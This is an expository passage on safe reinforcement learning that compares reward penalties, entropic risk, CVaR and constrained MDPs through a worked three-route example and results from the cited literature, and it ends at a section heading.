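# Risk-sensitive rewards and constrained Markov decision processes for excluding unsafe policies in model-based reinforcement learning

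## Policies, rewards and learned models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer of the task assigns a numerical reward to the outcome of each action, and a learning algorithm searches for a way of acting that earns a high total. Danger affects this search only if the designer has included it in the task. A delivery robot whose reward depends only on speed may learn to cut across a busy road.

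Researchers have two main ways to steer the search away from unsafe policies. They can change the reward or the objective so that risk counts against a policy, or they can set a limit on unsafe events and search only among policies that respect it, which makes the task a constrained Markov decision process. Both methods work with or without a learned model of the environment, which predicts what each action will lead to. An agent with a model can predict some accidents before they happen, provided the model is accurate.

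### Markov decision processes, policies and costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of this kind of task. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a reward for each transition, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. At each step, the agent observes its state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state drawn according to those probabilities. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

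A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities over actions, for each state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode (one run of the task), usually with later rewards discounted:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. Because the environment is random, the return is random too, as Grand-Clément notes. The usual objective is the mean return, but two policies with the same mean can differ greatly in how low their returns sometimes fall.

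The simplest policies are deterministic and stationary: they assign one fixed action to each state. To count them, take the states in turn. There are |A| choices for the first state, |A| for the second, and so on through all |S| of them, and each choice is independent of the others, so the number of policies is

$$|A| \times |A| \times \dots \times |A| = |A|^{|S|}.$$

*On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) gives the number of deterministic policies as kⁿ for k actions and n states. A robot with four possible moves has 4²⁵ deterministic policies on a five-by-five grid, about 1.1 quadrillion, and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ on a ten-by-ten grid. Policies that randomise or depend on the history add infinitely many more. When the policy is a neural network, the policy space (everything the algorithm could in principle return) contains every policy the network can express with some setting of its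 weights. Nobody can check the policies in such a space one at a time, so the algorithm has to exclude dangerous ones using a condition it can estimate for whichever policy it is considering. The policies that meet the condition form the safe policy set.

Most such conditions use a cost, a second signal that records unsafe events separately from the reward. Like rewards, costs add up over an episode, and their total has a mean. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that if the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure. The two are exactly equal when a failure ends the episode and nothing is discounted. In tasks where unsafe events can recur, the expected cost is the average number of events per episode, so a value of 25 means 25 unsafe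 events in an average episode.

### Three routes to a goal

In a small example of the conflict between reward and safety, an agent has to reach a goal by a short, middle or long route. The shorter routes give a higher reward but are more dangerous. A failure ends the episode, gives a reward of 0 and incurs a cost of 1. There is no discounting.

| Route | Reward on arrival | Probability of failure | Mean return | Expected cost |
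|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.04 | 0.96 × 8 = 7.68 | 0.04 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The agent chooses among three routes in a single state, so there are three deterministic policies. An agent that maximises mean return takes the short route, which is the most dangerous. Randomising between routes cannot achieve a higher mean return, because the mean of a mixture never exceeds the mean of its best component. Over 1,000 episodes, the short route yields about 9,000 points and 100 failures, compared with 6,000 points and no failures for the long route.

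The agent could keep choosing the short route even if that route became more dangerous while the others stayed the same. Its mean return would be 10 × (1 − p), where p is its probability of failure, and this stays above the middle route's 7.68 until p passes 0.232. The agent could therefore keep taking a route that fails more than one time in five. The reward counts a failure only as the loss of ten points and leaves out any damage or injury it causes.

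*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which two policies have mean returns of 311 and 310, plus an identical later term. Maximising the mean selects the first policy. But its worst outcome is 44, while the second policy's is still 310, so the agent risks a return 266 lower to gain one point on average. García and Fernández call maximising the mean a risk-neutral objective because it ignores everything else about the distribution of rewards, including the variance.

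A reward can also discourage risk too strongly. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond without falling in. The shortest path is the riskiest, but if the bonus for avoiding risk is too large, the robot stays so far from the water that it never reaches the rock. In the three-route example, the agent would make the corresponding mistake by staying at the start, where it is perfectly safe but earns nothing.

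### Learning with a model and without one

So far we have assumed that the failure probabilities are known. A real agent has to learn about them from experience, and methods differ in what they keep from that experience.

A model-free method adjusts the policy, or an estimate of each action's return, directly from the rewards it receives. In the three-route task, it could keep a running average for each route, and after many episodes the averages would settle near 9.0, 7.68 and 6.0. The method could then choose the route with the highest mean, but it could not recover the short route's one-in-ten failure rate from these averages, because a route that always returns 9 would also average 9.0.

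A model-based method keeps an account of what happened and builds predictions from it. Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, summarise the approach as learning a dynamics model from data and then using it to optimise behaviour. In practice this is a loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
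2. The algorithm fits a model to the records. In a small task this can be a matter of counting: if 10 of 100 trips on the short route failed, the model puts the probability of failure at 0.10. In a large task the model is usually a neural network that predicts the next state, and often the reward and cost as well.
3. The algorithm uses the model to plan, or to train a policy on simulated experience.
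4. The agent acts on the result, which produces new data for the next round.

Model-based methods differ in how they use the learned model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes model-based planning, where the agent uses the model to work out a sequence of actions, from model-based policy optimisation, where the model speeds up the training of an otherwise model-free policy. A planner uses the model while the agent is operating, whereas a trained policy may no longer need it.

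The traditional argument for learning a model is that it can reduce the number of real interactions an agent needs. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) makes this argument and adds that success depends critically on how well the model predicts. A second argument, which concerns safety, is that an agent with a model can re-evaluate its routes without new interactions when the penalty for failure changes. If the designer decides after training that a failure should count as a loss of 50 points, an agent whose model separates arrivals from failures can recompute the value of each route at once: 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 4.0 for the short one, 5.68 for the middle one and still 6.0 for the long one. An agent that kept only the average reward for each route has to try the routes again, and fail on some attempts, to learn the new values. The recomputation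 is only as good as the estimate of 0.10, though, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that model inaccuracies cause particular trouble when an optimiser uses the model.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A policy can be safe even if the training that produced it was not. Suppose an agent tries each of the three routes 100 times and then always takes the long one. Its final policy never fails, but training causes 14 failures on average, 10 on the short route and 4 on the middle one. These failures do no harm in a simulator, but the first one could destroy a physical robot.

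Definitions of safe reinforcement learning differ on whether safety constraints must hold during both training and deployment or only one of them. García and Fernández include work that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so either is enough. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as satisfying the constraints during both. The second standard is much harder to meet, and a result that meets the first may have no bearing on it.

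In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei report the average return and average total cost per episode for the finished policy. For training, they report the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of steps the agent took. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and their limit on expected cost is 25 per episode, so a training run that kept to the limit on average would have a cost rate of 0.025. The simpler robots in their experiments trained for 10 million steps, and at that rate a run would contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

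Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe phases can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, similarly object that a limit on expected cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. For the training phase, they instead count consecutive unsafe steps, reasoning that a robot that stays inside a danger zone is in worse trouble than one that briefly crosses its edge.

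Ray and colleagues argue that model-free methods that do not store and reuse past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, which sets a minimum on their training cost. They therefore considered memory-based and model-based methods especially interesting. A learned model lowers that minimum but does not necessarily remove it, since the agent must still learn about the danger from its own accidents, from earlier data or from a designer who describes the hazard in advance.

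### The usual test environments

Researchers test these methods mostly in simulation, on a handful of standard tasks. The smallest are gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares, some of them dangerous. Gridworlds have few enough states and actions to list in a table, so researchers can often compute the best safe policy exactly and compare the learned policy with it. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) names DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds as a testing ground for tabular methods, though Ray and colleagues note that only one of those gridworlds is meant for measuring safe exploration.

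Cart-pole is a problem from control engineering in which a cart on a track has to balance an upright pole by moving left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Adding a position limit makes it a safety task, because the cart may have to correct a falling pole without leaving the permitted stretch of track. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a suite for such control problems, in which the experimenter can specify constraints and disturb the controls, the measurements or the physical properties of the system.

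Safety Gym is the common benchmark for high-dimensional control. OpenAI announced it in November 2019 (*Safety Gym*), and the paper by Ray and colleagues documents it. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane, Car, which has two independently driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. Each has to reach a series of goal positions, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The unsafe elements are hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other step. The suite rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot memorise one safe path. Of the 27 ready-made environments, 18 contain unsafe elements, at two densities, and the other 9 have none and are for debugging.

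Support for the software that Safety Gym runs on ended after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on current software and added two robots, tasks with speed limits, tasks for several agents and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. They kept 25 as the cost limit in their comparisons, and Hazra and colleagues (2025) used the same limit, with episodes of 1,000 steps in the navigation tasks. Model-based agents have also been tested on the suite, including in *SafeDreamer* (2023), which used five of its tasks but rearranged the cameras and changed the state representation to make the model easier to learn. Scores from different papers are therefore not always for the same problem.

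Ordinary reinforcement learning on Safety-Gymnasium gives the same result as the three-route example, on a larger scale. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, on reward alone in 26 single-agent tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit in every one. The smallest excess was 31%, for the four-legged robot pushing a box. The average cost per episode was about 48 in the basic goal task with the Point robot, nearly twice the limit, and about 400 in the Car robot's button task. The experimenters chose the limit, and a policy that meets it can still spend 25 of its 1,000 steps, on average, in contact with something it should have avoided.

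## Rewards and objectives that count risk

PPO's objective did not penalize unsafe steps. Researchers have changed the objective in two ways and call both "risk-sensitive". The first subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. The second keeps the reward unchanged and replaces the mean return with a risk measure, a number that drops when returns vary widely or are sometimes very low.

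A penalty applies to events that the designer has marked as unsafe, while a risk measure responds to low returns, whatever their cause. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give the example of a chemical plant that may explode. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the return to also reflect the harm from an explosion when human lives are at stake.

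### A penalty for unsafe events

With a fixed penalty weight w, the agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi),$$

where J_R is the expected return of policy π and J_C is its expected cost. The weight is the number of reward points that the agent will give up to avoid one unit of expected cost. In the three-route task, the scores are 9.0 − 0.10w for the short route, 7.68 − 0.04w for the middle one and 6.0 for the long one.

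| Route | w = 0 | w = 10 | w = 30 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Middle | 7.68 | 7.28 | 6.48 | 5.68 |
| Long | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The short and middle routes tie when 0.06w = 1.32, which gives w = 22. The middle and long routes tie when 0.04w = 1.68, which gives w = 42. The short route is therefore best when w is below 22, the middle one when w is between 22 and 42, and the long one when w is above 42.

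The penalty changes the ranking of the three routes but doesn't remove any of them from the policy space, whatever the value of w, so a change elsewhere in the reward can reorder them again. Suppose the designer sets w = 30, so that the agent takes the middle route, and later raises the reward for arriving by the short route from 10 to 12. The short route's score becomes 10.8 − 3.0 = 7.8, which beats the middle route's 6.48, and the agent goes back to a route that fails one time in ten. To remove a policy, the designer needs a limit, either on expected cost or, as with a violation measure, on the predicted danger of individual actions.

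Geibel and Wysotzki object that a large negative reward for accidents leaves the probability of an accident unknown. A designer who will accept a 5% failure rate cannot choose w from that figure alone, because the right value also depends on the returns and failure rates of all the routes, which the agent has not yet learned.

Some policies are not optimal at any weight. If the middle route's mean return were 7.0 instead of 7.68, it would beat the short route only when w was above 33.3 and the long route only when w was below 25, so it could never beat both. At w = 30, the short and long routes both score 6.0 and the middle one 5.8. Yet among the three routes, the middle one would still be the best choice for a designer who accepts a 5% failure rate. No weight selects it because a mixture of the other two routes has a higher mean return at the same expected cost. An agent that takes the short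 route 40% of the time and the long route 60% of the time has an expected cost of 0.04, the same as the middle route, and a mean return of 7.2.

### Risk measures of the return

The oldest risk measure in this literature is entropic risk, also known as exponential utility. *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (2023), a survey, traces its use in controlled Markov chains to Howard and Matheson and credits a series of works by Peter Whittle in the 1980s with a major revival. According to *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), it was still the most common choice in research on autonomous systems. For a random return R, the agent maximises

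$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta R}\right],$$

where a negative θ makes the agent risk-averse. As θ approaches 0, the value approaches the mean return.

At θ = −0.5, a failure with return 0 adds e⁰ = 1 to the average and an arrival with return 10 adds e⁻⁵ = 0.0067, so one failure counts as much as 148 arrivals. For the short route, the average is 0.90 × 0.0067 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.106. Dividing its logarithm, −2.24, by θ gives 4.49.

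The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) give an approximation for small θ, which in terms of return is the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. Many descriptions of entropic risk as a penalty on variance use this approximation. It is already misleading at θ = −0.5, where it gives 6.75, 7.07 and 6.00 for the three routes. These values favour the middle route, while the exact formula favours the long one.

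Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within the worst fraction α of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_R(u)\,du,$$

where q_R(u) is the return that a fraction u of cases fall below. With α = 0.10, failures fill the whole of the short route's worst tenth, so its CVaR is 0. On the middle route the worst tenth consists of 4% failures and 6% arrivals, which gives 0.06 × 8 / 0.10 = 4.8.

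| Route | Mean return | Entropic value, θ = −0.5 | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9.0 | 4.49 | 0 |
| Middle | 7.68 | 5.71 | 4.8 |
| Long | 6.0 | 6.00 | 6.0 |

Both measures select the long route at these settings, but at milder settings they select the short or middle route. With entropic risk, the short route ranks first until θ falls to about −0.24, and the middle route ranks first from there to about −0.46. With CVaR, the short route ranks first when α is above 0.34, and the middle route when α is between 0.16 and 0.34. Like a penalty, a risk measure changes how the policies rank but does not exclude any of them.

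*On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) finds that the two criteria differ significantly in how easily people can interpret them and how efficiently a computer can optimise them. The fraction α is easy to interpret, but θ depends on the units of reward, so a designer who doubles every reward has to halve θ to keep the same ranking. However, CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so a route that failed half the time would score 0 in the worst 10% of cases, the same as the short route.

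Risk measures also make optimisation harder. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) cites a proof that finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance in a discounted MDP is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof holds even when the agent knows the transition probabilities, so a perfect learned model would not remove the difficulty.

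Discounting also makes an agent with entropic risk less cautious as an episode goes on, which is a serious defect if the designer wants steady caution. In a discounted task with finitely many states and actions, a risk-neutral agent always has an optimal policy that doesn't depend on the time step. *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (2016) notes that an agent with entropic risk may not have such a policy, and *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) likewise describes the optimal policies as time-dependent. Every reward from step t onwards carries a factor of at most γᵗ in the exponent, so the agent behaves at that step as if its risk aversion were θγᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and θ = −0.5, that is about −0.17 after ten steps. The agent would take the long route if it faced the choice at the start of an episode,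 but the short one if it faced the same choice ten steps later.

### Adjusting the weight to meet a risk limit

Geibel and Wysotzki use a weighted sum of return and risk, and their algorithm searches for the weight. The designer names a set of error states, such as a pressure above the permitted maximum, and an episode ends when the agent enters one. The risk of state x under policy π is the probability that this happens:

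$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\text{some later state } x_i \text{ is an error state} \mid x_0 = x).$$

Because this probability equals an expected total cost, the agent can learn it in the same way as a return. It keeps two value functions: Q(x, u) for the expected return after action u in state x, and Q̄(x, u) for the risk. It updates both after every step and chooses the action with the highest value of

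$$\xi\,Q(x,u) - \bar{Q}(x,u),$$

where ξ is the weight on return. If the two functions use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to a penalty of w = 1/ξ for entering an error state.

The designer also sets a limit ω on the risk. Training starts with ξ = 0, so the agent ignores return and learns an approximately minimum-risk policy. If that policy's risk exceeds ω, the limit probably cannot be met. Otherwise the algorithm repeatedly raises ξ by a small step and trains the agent until its policy settles, stopping when the risk exceeds ω. Raising ξ from 0 is equivalent to lowering the penalty w from infinity.

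In the three-route example with ω = 0.05, the agent begins on the long route, then moves to the middle one when ξ passes 1/42 and to the short one when ξ passes 1/22. The short route's risk of 0.10 exceeds the limit, so the algorithm returns the middle route. But if the middle route's mean return were 7.0, the agent would jump from the long route to the short one at ξ = 1/30, and the algorithm would return the long route even though the middle one was better and met the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki call their algorithm a heuristic and acknowledge that its result is generally suboptimal for the constrained problem. Later methods often let the penalty both rise and fall. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), for example, uses a Lagrange multiplier that increases when the expected cost exceeds its limit and decreases otherwise.

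Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges. One goal lay beside the error states and the other in the far corner. Each move missed its intended direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earned 1 point, and entering an error state had no explicit penalty. With the risk limit ω set to 0.13, the minimum-risk policy kept all 25 other squares within the limit and had a mean value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk had a mean value of 0.46 but left two squares over the limit. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that kept all 25 squares within the limit. Keeping every square within the limit therefore lowered the mean value by at most about 4% in this grid.

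The main experiment was a control task from the chemical industry. A tank with a random inflow feeds a distillation column, which works best when the tank's outflow is 0.8. At each of 16 steps, the agent picks one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and its reward is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 with a mostly analytical method that assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller, one that observes the tank level and one that follows a fixed sequence of outflows. They trained each kind ten times and tested every policy in 1,000 runs.

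| Controller | Squared deviation, 20% risk allowed | Squared deviation, 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' fixed sequence | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, observes the level | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Learned, fixed sequence | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The controller that observes the level had 38% less deviation than Li and colleagues' solution at the looser limit and 59% less at the tighter one. Much of this advantage probably comes from the observations, because Li and colleagues' solution fixes all its outflows in advance. The learned fixed sequence was 15% better than Li and colleagues' solution at the looser limit and 29% worse at the tighter one. Halving the permitted risk raised the observing controller's deviation by a factor of about 2.6. In a harder version that also limited the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk the agent reached was 0.062, so it could not have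 met a 5% limit.

The tank also shows how a risk measure of return can fail to reflect danger. Geibel and Wysotzki ran an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch with a parameter that sets how strongly the agent seeks or avoids variability in its return. Changing the parameter made no difference. The agent set the outflow to 0.8 at every step, which gives a return of 0 in every episode, the best possible, with no variance. With average inflows, that policy fills the tank to 0.74 within four steps, just below the maximum of 0.75, so a little extra inflow pushes it over the limit. Because an overflow did not lower the return, no degree of aversion to low or variable returns could discourage it. Entropic risk and CVaR do better on the three routes only because an agent that fails there happens to lose the reward for arriving.

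### A penalty that puts every unsafe action last

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent is model-free and learns about error states by entering them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a learned model so that the agent can predict many accidents instead of having them. They also work out how large the penalty has to be. Their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), requires the engineer to supply only a test that identifies unsafe states.

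An agent may be unable to avoid an unsafe state even before it reaches one. For example, a car may not have hit a pedestrian yet but be too close to avoid a collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within some horizon H*, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is the time it needs to brake to a halt.

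They then change the task so that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −K at every step. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an agent that takes an unsafe action can collect at most r_max for H* steps before the penalties begin:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - K\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action therefore beats every unsafe one if the first quantity is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives the condition on the penalty:

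$$K > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty K must exceed 0.106 per step if disaster follows within 10 steps, and 1.73 per step if it can take up to 100. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before the disaster and discounting shrinks the penalty more.

Unsafe policies are still in the policy space, but an optimal policy in the changed task never takes an unsafe action from a safe state. The result depends on determinism, which makes each action either safe or unsafe. On the short route, by contrast, the same action leads to the goal nine times out of ten. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments in an appendix, without experiments, but the sketch has a gap. They count an action as irrecoverable if the probability of eventual failure is at least p,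 and assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their bound on K is a fraction with denominator qγᴴ − p. They note that q cannot exceed p, but this makes the denominator negative, and with non-negative rewards no positive K then meets the requirement. Discounting is again the cause, because an action with a failure probability just under p can score worse than one just over p if its failure comes sooner.

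Computing the best action requires the true dynamics, which the agent does not have. For their theory, Thomas and colleagues assume a calibrated model, which predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent evaluates each action by the worst state in the set, so its estimates never exceed the true values. If some action has an estimated value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest estimate is safe. In states far from the agent's experience, a calibrated model may have to predict so many possible next states that no action's estimate reaches this value, in which case the theorem does not guarantee safety.

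The practical algorithm departs from this theory, so the safety theorem does not cover it. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on all the data so far and simulates 10 steps ahead from states the agent has actually visited, picking one model at random for each step. A longer simulation would catch slower disasters but let prediction errors build up. The algorithm sets K from the condition above, using the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. To estimate an action's value, it averages over the models' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better and suspected that the worst case was too conservative and hampered exploration.

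Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots were rewarded for moving forward. An episode ended in a violation if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward would not already encode safety. They also removed contact forces from the ant's and humanoid's observations, because these forces are difficult to model. They compared SMBPO with MBPO, the model-based algorithm it builds on, and with four model-free safety methods, averaging over five training runs for each.

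Thomas and colleagues report that their algorithm achieved returns similar to or better than those of the model-free methods "with a fraction of the violations" during training. They show the results as curves without stating the number of violations, so the size of the improvement is hard to determine. MBPO learned about as quickly as their algorithm but had more violations. The comparison with MBPO is the best evidence for the penalty because the two algorithms share a model and a training procedure. The advantage over the model-free methods may come partly from the model. When Thomas and colleagues set K by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning.

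### Breakdown under strong risk aversion

A long-standing objection to strong risk aversion is that an agent with too much of it cannot act sensibly, or cannot act at all. Control theorists call the extreme case "neurotic breakdown". They usually work with costs, so the agent minimises (1/θ) log E[exp(θ × total cost)], and a positive θ makes it risk-averse. According to Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, in a system with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, this quantity is infinite for every policy once θ is too large, so the agent cannot choose between them.

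*Risk Sensitive Utility* works through a small case. An object is at distance x from its target, and a control u moves it to x − u, plus Gaussian noise with variance Σ. The cost is half of Ru² plus S times the squared remaining distance, so R is the price of control and S the price of missing the target. The best control is

$$u = \frac{Sx}{S + R - \theta\Sigma SR}.$$

With S, R and Σ all equal to 1, this is x/(2 − θ). A risk-neutral agent covers half the distance, an agent with θ = 0.5 covers two thirds, and an agent with θ close to 1 covers almost all of it. In this system, more risk aversion makes the agent act more forcefully. The expected exponential is infinite for every control once θ reaches 1, because from that point the exponentiated cost of a large disturbance grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks. This agrees with the condition in Stanford's slides, but the notes place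 the breakdown at θ = 2, where the formula for u becomes infinite.

A large penalty can cause a different failure, inaction, even when all values are finite. Suppose the long route is closed and the agent can also stay at the start, for a return of 0 and no cost. The middle route's score, 7.68 − 0.04w, falls below 0 when w exceeds 192, and the agent then stays at the start, much like Hazra and colleagues' robot that kept away from the pond. An agent that maximises the entropic value of its return would still set out at any finite θ, because its worst possible return on either open route is 0, the same as for staying, and its return is usually higher.

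Some tasks are not at risk of breakdown. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) reports that when all rewards are non-negative, a risk-averse agent's optimal exponential utility is always finite and a deterministic stationary policy achieves it. This result applies to the three routes. However, Moehle warns in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) that finite costs at every step are not enough to prevent breakdown. In the example of the object and its target, every cost is finite, but costs have no upper limit.

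Where breakdown is possible, the designer can keep θ below the critical value. In one example with known dynamics from Stanford's slides, raising θ from 0 to 1.25 increased the mean cost from 0.3202 to 0.3347 (about 5%) and reduced the standard deviation from 0.3866 to 0.3543 (about 8%). Raising θ further to 2 increased the mean by another 15%, to 0.3858, but reduced the standard deviation by only another 2%, to 0.3475. Moehle's own method plans against a single disturbance that is bad but still reasonably likely. In his simulation of a battery supplying an uncertain load, it reduced the risk of a very bad outcome with a negligible effect on average performance.

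Risk aversion can also be confined to a filter that checks each action. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) leaves the task policy unchanged and uses entropic risk in a filter that replaces any action that is not safe enough with the nearest one that is. The filter requires the entropic risk of the next state's expected future cost to stay below a threshold ξ (not Geibel and Wysotzki's weight ξ), while the safe region extends to a higher level ξ̄. The probability of leaving the safe region in one step is then at most exp(−θ(ξ̄ − ξ)). With θ = 1 and a margin ξ̄ − ξ of 3, this bound is about 5% per step, which guarantees only about a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. A larger θ tightens the bound but makes the requirement harder to satisfy, and as θ grows without limit the filter has to guard against the worst case.

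Prashanth and Fu recommend putting risk in a constraint, so that the designer does not have to choose θ. In a traffic control problem, the designer could require a 99% chance that a delay lasts less than an hour, which is much easier to judge than a value of θ.

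## Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) leaves the reward unchanged and puts the risk in a constraint. It is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a budget for each. Most of its theory goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With a single cost c and a budget d, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

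where J_R is again the expected return and J_C the expected total cost, usually with the same discounting. The safe policy set is

$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \{\pi : J_C(\pi) \le d\}.$$

A policy outside this set is excluded, however high its return. The set depends on the costs and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so changing the reward cannot bring an excluded policy back.

In the three-route task, a budget of d = 0.05 excludes the deterministic policy that always takes the short route. The better of the other two deterministic policies takes the middle route and has a mean return of 7.68. But a policy may also choose its route at random, and one that takes the short route only occasionally can stay within the budget.

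### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The return is a complicated function of the policy, because the choice in one state affects which states the agent reaches later. It becomes simple if we describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. This description is the policy's occupancy measure:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

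A visit at step t is weighted by γᵗ to match the discounting of rewards. The expected return is then the sum of x(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s,a) c(s,a), so both are linear in x.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For each state, the total number of visits has to equal the number of starts in that state plus the number of arrivals from other states or from the state itself. With ρ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the whole problem is

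$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,\\
& \sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. In the resulting policy, the probability of action a in state s is x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state. For example, if the agent visits a junction four times on average and turns left on one of those visits, it turns left with probability 1/4.

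For the ten-by-ten grid with four moves, the linear program covers every deterministic and randomised policy with only 400 variables and 100 flow constraints. It requires the transition probabilities P, so an agent that doesn't know its environment must first learn a model of it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) estimates P by counting transitions and solves a similar program before every episode.

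As Efroni and colleagues note, the set of occupancy measures is convex: any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, the measures with expected cost exactly d lie on a flat surface, and the budget excludes those on the higher-cost side. In the three-route task, the occupancy measure is the probability of each route. These measures form a triangle with one route at each corner, and the budget cuts off the short route's corner along a straight line, removing 5/12 of the area. The remaining region has four corners, and at least one of them is optimal because the return is also linear.

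| Corner | Short | Middle | Long | Mean return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Always middle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.68 | 0.04 |
| Short or middle | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 7.90 | 0.05 |
| Short or long | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 7.50 | 0.05 |

### Why the best policy can be random

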